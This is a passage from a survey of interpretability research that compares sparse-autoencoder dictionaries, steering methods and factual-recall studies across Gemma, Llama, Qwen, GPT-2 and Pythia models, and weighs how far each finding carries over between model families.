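In early 2025 Gallifant and colleagues reported that classifiers built from Gemma 2's dictionary features beat classifiers trained on the model's activations at several safety-related tasks. At about the same time, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) reached a more negative conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They expected dictionary features to help most under difficult conditions, such as few training examples, wrong labels, unbalanced classes, or test data that differs from the training data, because a classifier that starts from meaningful concepts should need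 less evidence to find the relevant one.

Dictionary features did sometimes win on individual datasets, so Kantamneni and Engels tested whether adding them to a combination of ordinary methods improved results. They found no consistent gain. They also tried using features to spot misleading correlations and poor-quality data. Both uses looked promising at first, but simple methods without a dictionary gave similar results.

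The choice of model is unlikely to explain the disagreement with Gallifant and colleagues, since both teams relied heavily on Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope. The strength of the baselines is a more likely explanation. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that Kantamneni and colleagues' early results favoured dictionary features, but the advantage disappeared when they put more effort into the competing methods. This is fairly strong evidence, because the same researchers got both results. But the two teams also used different tasks, and nobody seems to have run Gallifant and colleagues' tasks against the stronger baselines, so the explanation is likely but unconfirmed.

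*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Gemma 2's activations can be used to tell if a question is answerable from the information given. Probes on the residual stream outperformed dictionary features, at least on questions like those used in training.

The other study came from the Google DeepMind team that had built Gemma Scope. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training examples. Linear probes did better than dictionary features and needed little compute. Dictionaries specialised for chat closed about half of the gap but were still not competitive. The choice of training text therefore seems to explain part of the weakness, as it did with refusal on Qwen.

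Partly because of this result, the DeepMind team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Nine months later it nevertheless released Gemma Scope 2, describing it as a tool that the community might still find useful. Researchers who start with Gemma 3 because of its dictionaries are therefore relying on a method about which the team itself has become more cautious. This may be reasonable, because a dictionary can suggest concepts that nobody had thought to look for, while a linear probe needs labelled examples of something the researcher already wants to detect. The classification studies provide little evidence about how well dictionaries suggest new concepts.

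### Can the benchmarks tell good dictionaries from bad ones?

Kantamneni and Engels also warn that a dictionary's reconstruction error may be a poor guide to its usefulness. SAEBench uses other measures of quality, but it has no list of the model's true features to check them against. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six of SAEBench's tests, mainly on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

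Two of the tests did badly. Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one trained on examples in which all the doctors are men. The tester deletes the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias goes away. In targeted probe perturbation, the tester deletes the features that matter most to one classifier and checks whether related classifiers still work.

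Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary, changing only the random seed. From the spread of the scores he calculated how far apart two dictionaries must be before a single run of each can separate them:

smallest reliable difference ≈ 3.93 × standard deviation of the scores

When the second test deleted 50 features, the average score was 0.094 and the standard deviation was 0.021, so two dictionaries would have to differ by about 0.083 to be told apart, which is nearly as large as the average score. When 500 features were deleted, both tests gave lower scores as training went on, which would imply that an untrained dictionary is better than a trained one.

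In another experiment, Chanin trained four variants of one autoencoder design, with three seeds each, and applied 34 measures to them. Only seven reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the other 27, a different variant scored best for each seed. If a developer trains only one copy of each variant and reports the best score, that result may be due to chance.

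Most of this probably isn't specific to Gemma 2. Chanin repeated the noise measurements on three dictionaries from other model families and saw a similar pattern. He also built artificial activations from 16,384 known features, so he had a correct answer to check against without using a language model. On these, the bias-removal test could give lower scores to better dictionaries when it deleted many features. But the comparisons of variants all come from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and a different model or layer might separate the variants more clearly.

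The most reliable test in the audit, adapted from work by Kantamneni and Engels, trains classifiers on a few dictionary features across 113 datasets, compared with five in SAEBench's original version. Even this test distinguished poorly between variants of the same design. Small improvements on SAEBench are therefore weak evidence that one dictionary for Gemma 2 is better than another, and weaker evidence that the same design would be better on a different model.

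## Llama 3.1 8B

Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in July 2024, has public dictionaries, the main reason Gemma 2 became a default model. Researchers also like it because one of its versions is a capable chatbot. They often use it to study how a model follows instructions, why it refuses some requests, and whether changing its activations changes its answers. GPT-2 small and Pythia are little help with these questions because they only continue text.

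### A chat model that fits on one graphics card

Meta released a base version, trained to predict text, and an Instruct version, trained further to follow instructions. Both have the same architecture, so researchers can run the same text through both and compare their activations layer by layer. Any difference comes from the extra training. Either version fits on one good graphics card. A thorough circuit search still takes a lot of compute, but much of the work on chat behaviour doesn't need one.

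Steering is an example of a cheap experiment. It means adding a direction v to the activations h while the model writes:

new h = h + α × v / ‖v‖

Dividing v by its length ‖v‖ means that α alone sets how far the activation moves. To make the model answer in German, a researcher might take v to be the average activation on German text minus the average on English text. This takes little more computation than running the model, but the model must already be able to answer questions.

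### Llama Scope

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) provides 256 dictionaries for the base version of the model, published in October 2024, three months after Meta released it, so that other groups would not have to train their own. Each of the 32 layers has dictionaries for the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output, plus a transcoder, all in two sizes of about 32,000 and 131,000 features. Together the dictionaries have roughly 170 billion parameters, more than twenty times as many as the model they describe.

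He and colleagues had the dictionary keep only the 50 highest-scoring features for each token and set the rest to zero. When they applied this limit from the start, some features stayed unused until halfway through training, so they gradually lowered the limit to 50 over the first tenth of training. Afterwards they replaced the fixed count with a threshold that lets through 50 features on average. With the threshold, whether a feature is active depends only on its own score, not on whether 50 others scored higher.

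The larger dictionaries did find some new features. One was active only on text about Brexit, while its closest match in the smaller dictionary responded to historical movements in general. In a manual check, He and colleagues could not interpret about 10% of the features. They looked only at the texts that activated each feature most strongly, so the features may be less consistent at weaker activations.

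Llama Scope's training text is also public. It comes from SlimPajama, an open collection of web pages, code, books, scientific papers and other documents, whereas Google used its own data for Gemma Scope. Anyone who suspects that a feature is missing because of a gap in the training text can therefore check the text.

### Do the features carry over to the chat version?

Most people who study instruction following or refusal need features for the Instruct version, but He and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the base version. To check whether the dictionaries also worked on the Instruct version, they ran it on real chatbot conversations and replaced its residual-stream activations with the dictionaries' reconstructions, one layer at a time. They measured how much worse the model predicted text and how many features were active.

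The dictionaries worked well at every layer except the last, which comes just before the final rescaling step and the output. At layer 15, for example, the larger dictionary raised the prediction loss by 0.162 in the base version and by only 0.090 in the Instruct version. He et al. think this is because predicting the conversations was less sensitive to small errors in the activations, not because the dictionary suits the Instruct version better.

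The dictionaries performed only modestly worse on long texts. He et al. trained them on passages of up to 1,024 tokens. On documents of 8,192 tokens, the reconstruction error near the end was 12% higher than on the training data, and the average number of active features rose from 50 to 55.

This is good evidence that the residual-stream dictionaries can reconstruct the Instruct version's activations below the last layer. He and colleagues didn't test the dictionaries for attention and MLP outputs. The results are weaker evidence that a feature means the same thing in both versions, because they include only average loss and sparsity. These averages would barely show a gap like the missing refusal feature on Qwen 1.5, so a researcher who finds no refusal feature in Llama Scope should not conclude that the Instruct version has none.

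### Steering the language of the answer

Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *CLaS-Bench*, compared ways of controlling which language a model answers in. They took 70 open-ended questions, translated them into 31 other languages and tried to get answers in each of the 32 languages whatever the language of the question. A classifier identified the language of each answer, and a second language model, Qwen3-8B, rated whether the answer was relevant. They combined the two as follows:

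score = 2 × (share in the right language) × relevance / (share in the right language + relevance)

The score is a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low, so a good answer in the wrong language gets a low score. The models tested were Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Aya Expanse 8B, which was built for multilingual use.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Aya Expanse 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in English, such as "Respond in German" | 67.7 | 90.2 |
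| The same instruction in the target language | 67.3 | 88.9 |
| Difference between average activations | 84.5 | 83.1 |
| Changing neurons that are specific to one language | 80.1 | 84.2 |
| Difference between average features in a sparse autoencoder | 42.3 | not tested |

The ranking of methods depends on the model. Adding the activation difference beat a plain instruction by 17 points on Llama but lost to it by 7 on Aya. Llama often failed to follow the instruction. When Gurgurov and colleagues told it in English to respond in English, it did so for only 3.7% of the questions, roughly the share already in English. If they had tested only Llama, they could reasonably have concluded that steering controls language better than prompting does. Their abstract says that the activation difference consistently outperforms every other method, which is true of the averages on Llama but not on Aya.

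The sparse autoencoder method couldn't be run on Aya because nobody had released dictionaries for that model. The comparison that looks worst for dictionaries, 84.5 against 42.3, therefore comes from Llama alone.

### Why 42.3 is not a verdict on sparse autoencoders

In the dictionary method, Gurgurov and colleagues turned an activation into features, added the difference u between the average features for two languages, and turned the result back into an activation. They also added back whatever the dictionary had failed to reconstruct. With that correction the dictionary's reconstruction of the original activation cancels out of the calculation, and the method reduces to the following, where D is the decoder:

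new h = h + α × D(u / ‖u‖)

Both methods add a fixed vector to the activations and differ only in its direction and length. The dictionary's vector lacks any information about language that the dictionary doesn't capture, which is one of the explanations Gurgurov and colleagues offer. The direct method moves the activation by exactly α, but in the dictionary method the distance also depends on the lengths of the decoder's directions and how much they overlap, so a strength of 5 can be a strong push in one method and a weak one in the other.

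With the dictionary method, 29.5% of answers were in the right language and relevance was 74.3 out of 100, so the model mostly kept giving sensible answers in the wrong language. These two parts of the score are consistent with a weak push, but a push in the wrong direction could have the same effect.

The choice of layer adds to the uncertainty. The direct method did best at layer 20, out of all 32. For the dictionary method, Gurgurov and colleagues used dictionaries that another team had trained on the Instruct version, which were available only for layers 4, 12, 18, 20 and 25. The benchmark's other experiments suggest that language-specific information is concentrated in roughly the second half of the model, where only three of the five dictionaries are. The dictionary method worked best at layer 25, the last one available, and at strength 15, the highest tried, so a later layer or a higher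 strength might have worked better. The paper is also inconsistent about strength, listing 5 in the settings for its main results. If that setting produced the 42.3, the score may be lower than the best result they found.

The comparison is fairer at layer 20, where both methods were available and the direct method scored 84.5. If Gurgurov and colleagues chose layer 25 because it gave the dictionary method its highest score, that method did no better at layer 20. In that case, lack of access to the direct method's best layer can't explain the gap between the two methods. The gap might still be much smaller at another layer or with a stronger push. Llama Scope could have supplied the missing layers, although its dictionaries come from the base version of the model.

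Dictionary quality may also differ by language. The dictionary method scored 85.4 when the target was Chinese but only 10.0 when it was Japanese. The direct method scored 84.6 for Japanese, so Llama's activations contain a usable direction for Japanese that the dictionary method missed. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the dictionary's training text may not have covered all the languages well.

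Results on Gemma 2 9B also show how much depends on the way researchers use a dictionary. AxBench is a benchmark for steering a model towards a topic, such as baseball, and its developers had found that simple methods beat sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, kept the released Gemma Scope dictionaries but chose the features differently. They matched features to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, filtered out those with little effect on the output, and tuned the strength separately for each feature. Their steering came close to LoRA, a form of further training that takes little compute and that AxBench uses as a reference, though prompting the model still did better. Like a linear probe, their method needs labelled data.

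In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show that the features researchers usually pick, those active when a behaviour occurs, may have little effect on it. On the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Deleting the feature that ranked first by one such measure of activity barely changed this, while deleting the feature that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Across dictionaries for GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each activation, correctly predicted whether deleting a feature would raise or lower the answer's score in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for correlations. But the direct method in CLaS-Bench also relies on what varies with language in ordinary text, so this problem with choosing features can't alone explain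 why that method did so much better than the dictionary.

### What keeps researchers at 8 billion parameters

Memory is the most obvious obstacle to using a model larger than Llama 3.1 8B, though a larger model should be more useful if the 8B model is useful because it is a capable chatbot. At two bytes per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 takes 140 gigabytes, while an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre card, holds 80. The 405-billion-parameter version takes 810 gigabytes, too much for a server with eight H100s.

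Tools for tracing computations grow faster than the models do. A cross-layer transcoder needs one encoder per layer, plus a decoder from each layer to itself and every later layer. Barez and colleagues give the number of parameters as

N = (e × d² / 2) × (L² + 3L)

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of the activation at each token, and e is the number of features per layer divided by d. With e = 32, this gives:

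| Model | Layers (L) | Activation length (d) | Parameters in the transcoder | Memory at two bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 768 | 1.7 billion | 3.4 GB |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 301 billion | 0.6 TB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 7.1 trillion | 14 TB |

Llama 3.1 70B has about nine times as many parameters as the 8B version, but its transcoder would have about 24 times as many as the 8B's. Barez and colleagues estimate that training a set of cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours on an H100, assuming the card reaches half its theoretical speed. A group with eight cards would need about 20 days. The trained transcoders may also reproduce the model only roughly. When a cross-layer transcoder replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model, the most likely next word stayed the same on only about half the test prompts. Barez and colleagues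 think these difficulties explain why few studies have used cross-layer transcoders, even though a trained set can be reused for many analyses.

Researchers who can't afford to train their own dictionaries depend on what others release, and the first large collections offered little for models much larger than 8B. Gemma Scope covered only three layers of its largest model, and Llama Scope covered no model above 8B. A group that moved to a larger model would have lost much of the coverage that made the smaller one convenient.

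### Running larger models remotely

Researchers can avoid the memory problem by running experiments on someone else's hardware. *NNsight and NDIF* describes two tools for this. NNsight is a Python library built on PyTorch, the software most researchers use to write neural networks. A user writes ordinary-looking code to read or overwrite the activations at chosen layers, and NNsight records these steps as a graph of operations instead of running them immediately. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service that receives the graph, carries out the operations while running its own copy of the model, and returns the results.

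The user therefore doesn't need to download the model or hold it in memory. Many people can share one loaded copy because each person's changes are kept in a separate graph and don't alter the parameters. Patching and steering suit this arrangement because each needs only a modest number of runs and returns little data.

Remote access is less suited to training dictionaries, which takes many terabytes of activations per layer. A shared service isn't an obvious place to produce or move that much data. A thorough circuit search needs as many runs on a remote machine as on a local one, so remote access removes the need to own large GPUs but not the need for a lot of computation. It also covers only the models that the service's operators load, so it could create new default models.

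### Whether the default is moving

Researchers who still use Llama 3.1 8B could use newer models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026, when Llama 3.1 8B was two years old, that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. Researchers choose the older model in large part for the tools and earlier results that come with it.

Those advantages are no longer unique to Llama 3.1 8B. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng et al., 2026) provides dictionaries for every layer of seven models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. One is a chat model with 27 billion parameters and 64 layers, which takes about 54 gigabytes of memory and fits on a single H100. Gemma Scope 2 also covers every layer of a 27B chat model. A researcher with a data-centre card can now study a model more than three times the size of Llama 3.1 8B without training any dictionaries,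 at least for the residual stream.

Qwen-Scope also covers mixture-of-experts models, a design none of the older default models use. Its dictionaries describe the residual stream, so they show the combined output of the layers up to each point but not which of the smaller networks (the experts) contributed to it.

For most of the Qwen models, Deng and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the base version, using Qwen's private training text. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fills some of these gaps with dictionaries for the chat versions of Qwen3, which were trained on public text and cover attention and MLP outputs as well as the residual stream. These dictionaries give Qwen3 much of what made Llama 3.1 8B a convenient chat model to study.

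Some papers from 2026 have added newer models without dropping the old ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) evaluates released dictionaries for GPT-2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. *Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports tests on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which both date from 2024. Guo and colleagues used only GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and Jørgensen and Hansen used only Gemma 2. These papers suggest that Qwen is joining the default models, but they are too few to show whether it is replacing any. Barez and colleagues still say that most of the evidence on different sparse autoencoder designs comes from Llama and Gemma models.

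Results from different model families aren't automatically comparable, because the teams that build dictionaries exclude different activations. Llama Scope and Gemma Scope leave out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, while Qwen-Scope filters out unusually large activations and doesn't specify the exact cut-off. A difference in reconstruction quality between Llama and Qwen could therefore come from these exclusions, even if the models represent text in much the same way.

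## Factual recall retested on other model families

The claim that language models store facts in the MLPs of their middle layers comes mainly from work on GPT-style models. Researchers have since tested it, and a related claim about attention heads, on Pythia, Llama and Qwen.

The best-known evidence comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They worked mainly on GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. They used causal tracing to find where a fact passes through the model, and ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to rewrite the fact.

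### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

Causal tracing is a kind of activation patching. It takes three runs for the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the **clean run**, the model reads the prompt and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the **corrupted run**, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses track of which landmark the prompt names and will probably give a wrong answer.
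3. In the **restoration run**, they add the same noise but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer. The rest of the model runs as usual.

The effect of an activation is the change it makes to the probability of the right answer:

effect = P("Seattle") with the activation restored − P("Seattle") in the corrupted run

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts that the model had completed correctly. The noise reduced the average probability of the right word from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring activations helped most at the last token of the prompt in late layers, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there, and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. (The tokenizer splits "Needle" in two, so in this example that token is "le".) Restoring the residual stream at that token in layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points, almost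 half of the drop.

They then restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs added as much as 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs added 1.6.

In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored the residual stream at the last subject token but held the later MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, so their effect must have passed through the MLPs. Holding the attention outputs to their corrupted values did not have a similar effect. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add stored facts about it, and that attention heads in later layers then copy this information to the end of the prompt.

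### Rewriting a fact

ROME tests this account by changing one MLP. Suppose the subject produces a pattern k inside the MLP, and the MLP's output matrix W turns it into Wk. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, the researchers find an output v that leads to "Paris" and change the matrix so that it turns k into v:

new W = W + (v − Wk) × (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here C summarises the patterns that ordinary text produces in that MLP. Including it keeps the change from disturbing other facts. On GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more likely than the old one in 100% of test cases, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. On prompts about similar subjects, the correct answer was still the more likely one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing.

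*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ROME's success in editing facts confirms the tracing results, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, an edit at layer 6 should work best for the facts that tracing places near layer 6. But the correlation between the tracing effect at layer 6 and the success of an edit there was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Edits also worked well at every layer tested except the last. ROME's success therefore shows that changing an MLP can override a fact, but it is weak evidence about where the model had stored it.

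The tracing results also depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) used 145 pairs of factual prompts on GPT-2 XL to compare adding noise with swapping the subject for a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". With noise, the effect of the MLPs peaked clearly around layer 16. With swapped subjects, the peak was between a half and a fifth as high. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it would not reach on ordinary text, and they recommend swapping. But they don't claim that the noise results are illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping gave the sharper peak.

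In an appendix to their original paper, Meng and colleagues also traced facts in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, both from EleutherAI. MLPs at the last subject token again had a large effect, but attention in the first layers had a more visible effect than in GPT-2. They suggested that attention might store more of the facts in these models, or that models with fewer layers have to gather information about the subject more quickly.

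### When the prompt contradicts the stored fact

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested prompts that contradict what a model learned in training, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can either copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple". They chose GPT-2 small because earlier interpretability studies had used it most often, then repeated the work on Pythia 6.9B to see if the results carried over.

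The study used 10,000 prompts built from CounterFact, a dataset Meng and colleagues had made to test ROME. CounterFact pairs facts with false alternatives, and GPT-2 small favoured the false answer on 96% of the prompts.

To find out which components decide the answer, Ortu and colleagues used a method called the logit lens. It takes the output of a component partway through the model and applies the step that normally turns the final activations into scores for the next word. For each head and MLP, they calculated

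Δ = score it adds to "Google" − score it adds to "Apple"

A positive Δ favours copying and a negative Δ favours the stored fact. Attention affected Δ more than the MLPs did, and almost all of the effect came from later layers. Head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11 contributed about 70% of the total effect favouring the stored fact. They did this by attending to "Google" and lowering its score, and did little to raise the score of "Apple". Both are negative name mover heads in the IOI circuit.

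Ortu and colleagues then multiplied the attention from the last token to "Google" by five in each of these heads. The share of factual answers rose from 4% to 50%, although they changed only two of the model's 33,264 attention values on each prompt. In Pythia 6.9B, the same change to three heads raised the share from 30% to 50%. This is good evidence that the heads can determine the answer on these prompts, because the researchers changed them directly instead of relying on the logit lens alone.

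### What held up in the reproduction

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the study on both models and added Llama 3.1 8B. Ortu and colleagues had reported using only facts that the model completes correctly when the prompt contains no false statement, but Dotsinski and colleagues found that this was true of 9,137 of the 10,000 prompts for Pythia and only 5,179 for GPT-2 small. So in many of the GPT-2 prompts, the right answer may not have been a strong competitor to begin with.

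Dotsinski and colleagues rebuilt the datasets with stricter filters, and the main findings held in both models. Attention mattered more than the MLPs, a few late heads had most of the influence, and the heads that favoured the fact worked by suppressing the copied answer. One finding held only in GPT-2 small, where early layers encode the stored fact most strongly at the subject's position. In Pythia, the words that express the relation, such as "was developed by", matter more, as the original Pythia results had also shown.

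On Llama 3.1 8B, the intervention had much less effect.

| Model | Study | Heads changed | Factual answers before | Factual answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Ortu and colleagues | 2 | 4% | 50% |
| GPT-2 small | Dotsinski and colleagues | 2 | 5% | 46% |
| Pythia 6.9B | Ortu and colleagues | 3 | 30% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dotsinski and colleagues | 1 or 2 | 15% | 22% |

In Llama 3.1 8B, one head in layer 27 strongly favoured the copied answer, while many heads each gave the stored fact a little support. Switching off the layer 27 head had only a mild effect, and so did strengthening the two heads that most favoured the fact. Size is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference from Pythia 6.9B, because the Llama model is only slightly larger.

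Dotsinski and colleagues consider it possible that Llama spreads the work over more heads, or that the logit lens pointed to the wrong ones. They saw almost no activity in Llama's first 15 layers, and the last layer supplied about half of the final scores for both answers, which they could not explain. Earlier work had also found that the logit lens can be unreliable. If it misidentified the important heads, changing the ones it picked would do little even if Llama has a few specialised heads elsewhere. The experiment therefore shows that a method that worked on GPT-2 small and Pythia failed to find decisive heads in Llama, but it doesn't show that Llama has none.

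### Changing the prompt instead of the model

Dotsinski and colleagues also found that changing the prompts could matter as much as changing the model. When they replaced the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:"), GPT-2 small gave the factual answer 49.8% of the time without any intervention, about the same as the intervention had achieved on the original prompts. Strengthening the two heads as well raised the figure to 94%, but this excludes about 1,400 of the 4,329 prompts, on which the model gave neither of the two expected answers. Those failures make sense if the heads suppress copying but don't help the model recall the fact.

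The first word of the prompt also affected the result. With the two heads strengthened, GPT-2 small gave the factual answer 50% of the time when the prompt began with "Validate" but 31% when it began with "Review".

The prompts' subject matter was a bigger problem. More than half of the original GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or computers and electronics, and most of these were about which company made a product. The product's name often contains the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007", so the model could get the fact right by copying a word from the subject instead of recalling it. After the intervention, GPT-2 small mostly gave the factual answer in only three subject areas (vehicles, computers and electronics, and internet and telecoms) and still mostly gave the false answer in the rest. The heads with the most influence also differed slightly between areas.

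Dotsinski and colleagues found a weaker effect on a second dataset with a different mix of subjects. This result is tentative because only 228 of the dataset's prompts passed their filters.

The tests of opening words and subject areas used only GPT-2 small, so they don't show how much these factors matter in Pythia or Llama. The results still weaken the original case for generality, because Ortu and colleagues used the same kind of prompt, from the same source, on both GPT-2 small and Pythia. Some of the agreement between the two models may have come from the prompts.

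### Seventeen models

Dotsinski and colleagues tested a claim about which heads settle a conflict. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, returned to the earlier question of whether MLPs or attention do more to recall a fact. They tested 17 models:

- five GPT models, namely the four sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-J;
- three Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters;
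- five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters;
- four models that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training existing models further on the output of its own R1 model.

Three of the DeepSeek models started as Qwen models and one as a Llama model. So eight of the 17 models descend from Qwen, and the DeepSeek results are not independent evidence about another family.

For each model, Choe and colleagues used 100 CounterFact facts that the model completed correctly and ran three tests at the last token of the subject.

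1. **Restoration** is the causal tracing that Meng and colleagues used, with noise on the subject.
2. **Severing** starts with a restored activation, then holds either the MLP or the attention output to its corrupted value. The researchers measure how much of the restored effect disappears.
3. **Knockout** uses no noise. The researchers set the attention or MLP outputs to zero in five consecutive layers and look at the 50 words the model then ranks highest. They count how many are close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject.

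The main results compare one small or medium-sized model from each group. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, restoration pointed to early MLPs, as the earlier work would predict. In Qwen2.5 1.5B and the DeepSeek model based on it, early attention layers had a notably large effect. In the knockout experiments, blocking early attention caused a substantial drop in related words in the two Qwen-based models, while in GPT-2 XL and Llama the drop came from blocking early MLPs.

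Choe and colleagues got a different result when they severed the layers where the effect was most concentrated and measured how much of it was lost.

| Model | Effect lost when severing attention | Effect lost when severing MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek model based on Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

On this test, Qwen's results are much like Llama's, and the MLPs matter far more than attention in all four models. Choe and colleagues argue that severing underestimates attention because information can travel through other heads when one route is blocked, so they trust the knockout more.

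Another explanation is that early attention heads might collect information about who or what the subject is, which the MLPs might then use to look up facts about it. Restoring the attention output would help because it provides the MLPs with this information, and setting it to zero would hurt because it removes most of it. Severing attention after restoring the subject's representation would do little because the model would already have the information it needs. If so, attention in Qwen is necessary for recall but does not store the facts.

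Choe and colleagues made 100 prompts with single-token subjects, so attention had no earlier parts of the name to collect. Under restoration, early attention still had a stronger effect in the Qwen-based models than in the GPT models. This counts against the alternative explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a head can also attend to its own token and so carry the subject's identity forward.

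The researchers also calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality often used for incomes, to show how unevenly the effect was spread across layers. In the two Qwen-based models, the attention effect was concentrated in one early layer, which they took as a sign that attention plays a key role. But a concentrated effect isn't necessarily a large one. If one model has an effect of 1 in each of ten layers and another has an effect of 2 in a single layer, the second model's effect is more concentrated, but its total is only a fifth as large.

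### How clean is the split between families?

The contrast is less clear in the other 13 models. In the restoration test, early attention also contributed significantly in GPT-2 Large, and the Qwen family as a whole used both attention and MLPs. In the knockout test, Llama 3.2 3B and most of the Qwen models depended on early attention. The 7B DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results. Most of the GPT models, Llama 3.1 8B and the DeepSeek model based on Llama fit the original account fairly well.

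Choe and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture, but none of the design features they compared explains it. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 both use grouped-query attention, in which heads share some of their parameters, yet the researchers classed the Llama models they compared as MLP-based. The Qwen models they classed as attention-based have between 336 and 1,920 heads in total, and both Llama models fall within that range. MLP width and vocabulary size don't separate the families either. Llama 3.2 1B has only 16 layers and still relied on its MLPs, so having few layers, which Meng and colleagues had suggested as a cause, doesn't explain the difference either.

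Each family also had its own training text and training procedure, so the comparison can't separate their effects from those of architecture. The DeepSeek models mostly recalled facts in the same way as the models they started from, which suggests that the original training matters more than the later training on R1's output.

Choe and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B recalls facts mainly through early MLPs, as the GPT models do. But Dotsinski and colleagues could not find in it the few decisive attention heads that they found in GPT-2 small. Similarity to GPT models in one mechanism is therefore a poor guide to whether other findings will transfer.

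### If researchers had started with Qwen

If Meng and colleagues had begun with Qwen2.5 1.5B, they would probably have reached an account that includes the MLPs but gives early attention a larger part. On Qwen, restoration highlights early attention layers, and from that result alone they might well have proposed that attention stores facts. But they also ran a severing test, which points to the MLPs on Qwen. Their own results on GPT-J and GPT-NeoX suggested roughly the same combined account.

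An editing experiment might not have corrected a wrong guess about where a model recalls facts. Hase and colleagues found that edits to MLPs in GPT-J succeed at many layers, whether or not tracing points to those layers. Researchers could have taken a successful edit to Qwen's attention layers as confirmation of their guess. Choe and colleagues recommend that methods for editing Qwen target attention more than MLPs, but they did not test this, and the GPT-J results are a reason to doubt that tracing shows where to edit.

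So the choice of GPT-2 XL probably affected the emphasis more than the basic idea. It made early attention easy to leave out, and it became natural to assume that the short version of the claim, "MLPs store facts", applied to other models.

### Prompts, tokens and methods

Differences between models can also come from the way researchers tested them. The studies controlled for different things.

| Study | Models | What it varied apart from the model |
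|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-2, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX | Type of noise, and which tokens received it |
| Zhang and Nanda | GPT-2 XL for recall | Noise or swapped subjects, measure of success, number of layers patched together |
| Ortu and colleagues | GPT-2 small, Pythia 6.9B | How similar the true and false answers were |
| Dotsinski and colleagues | GPT-2 small, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Question format in all three models; opening word and subject area in GPT-2 small |
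| Choe and colleagues | 17 models from four groups | Subjects of one token, and three kinds of intervention |

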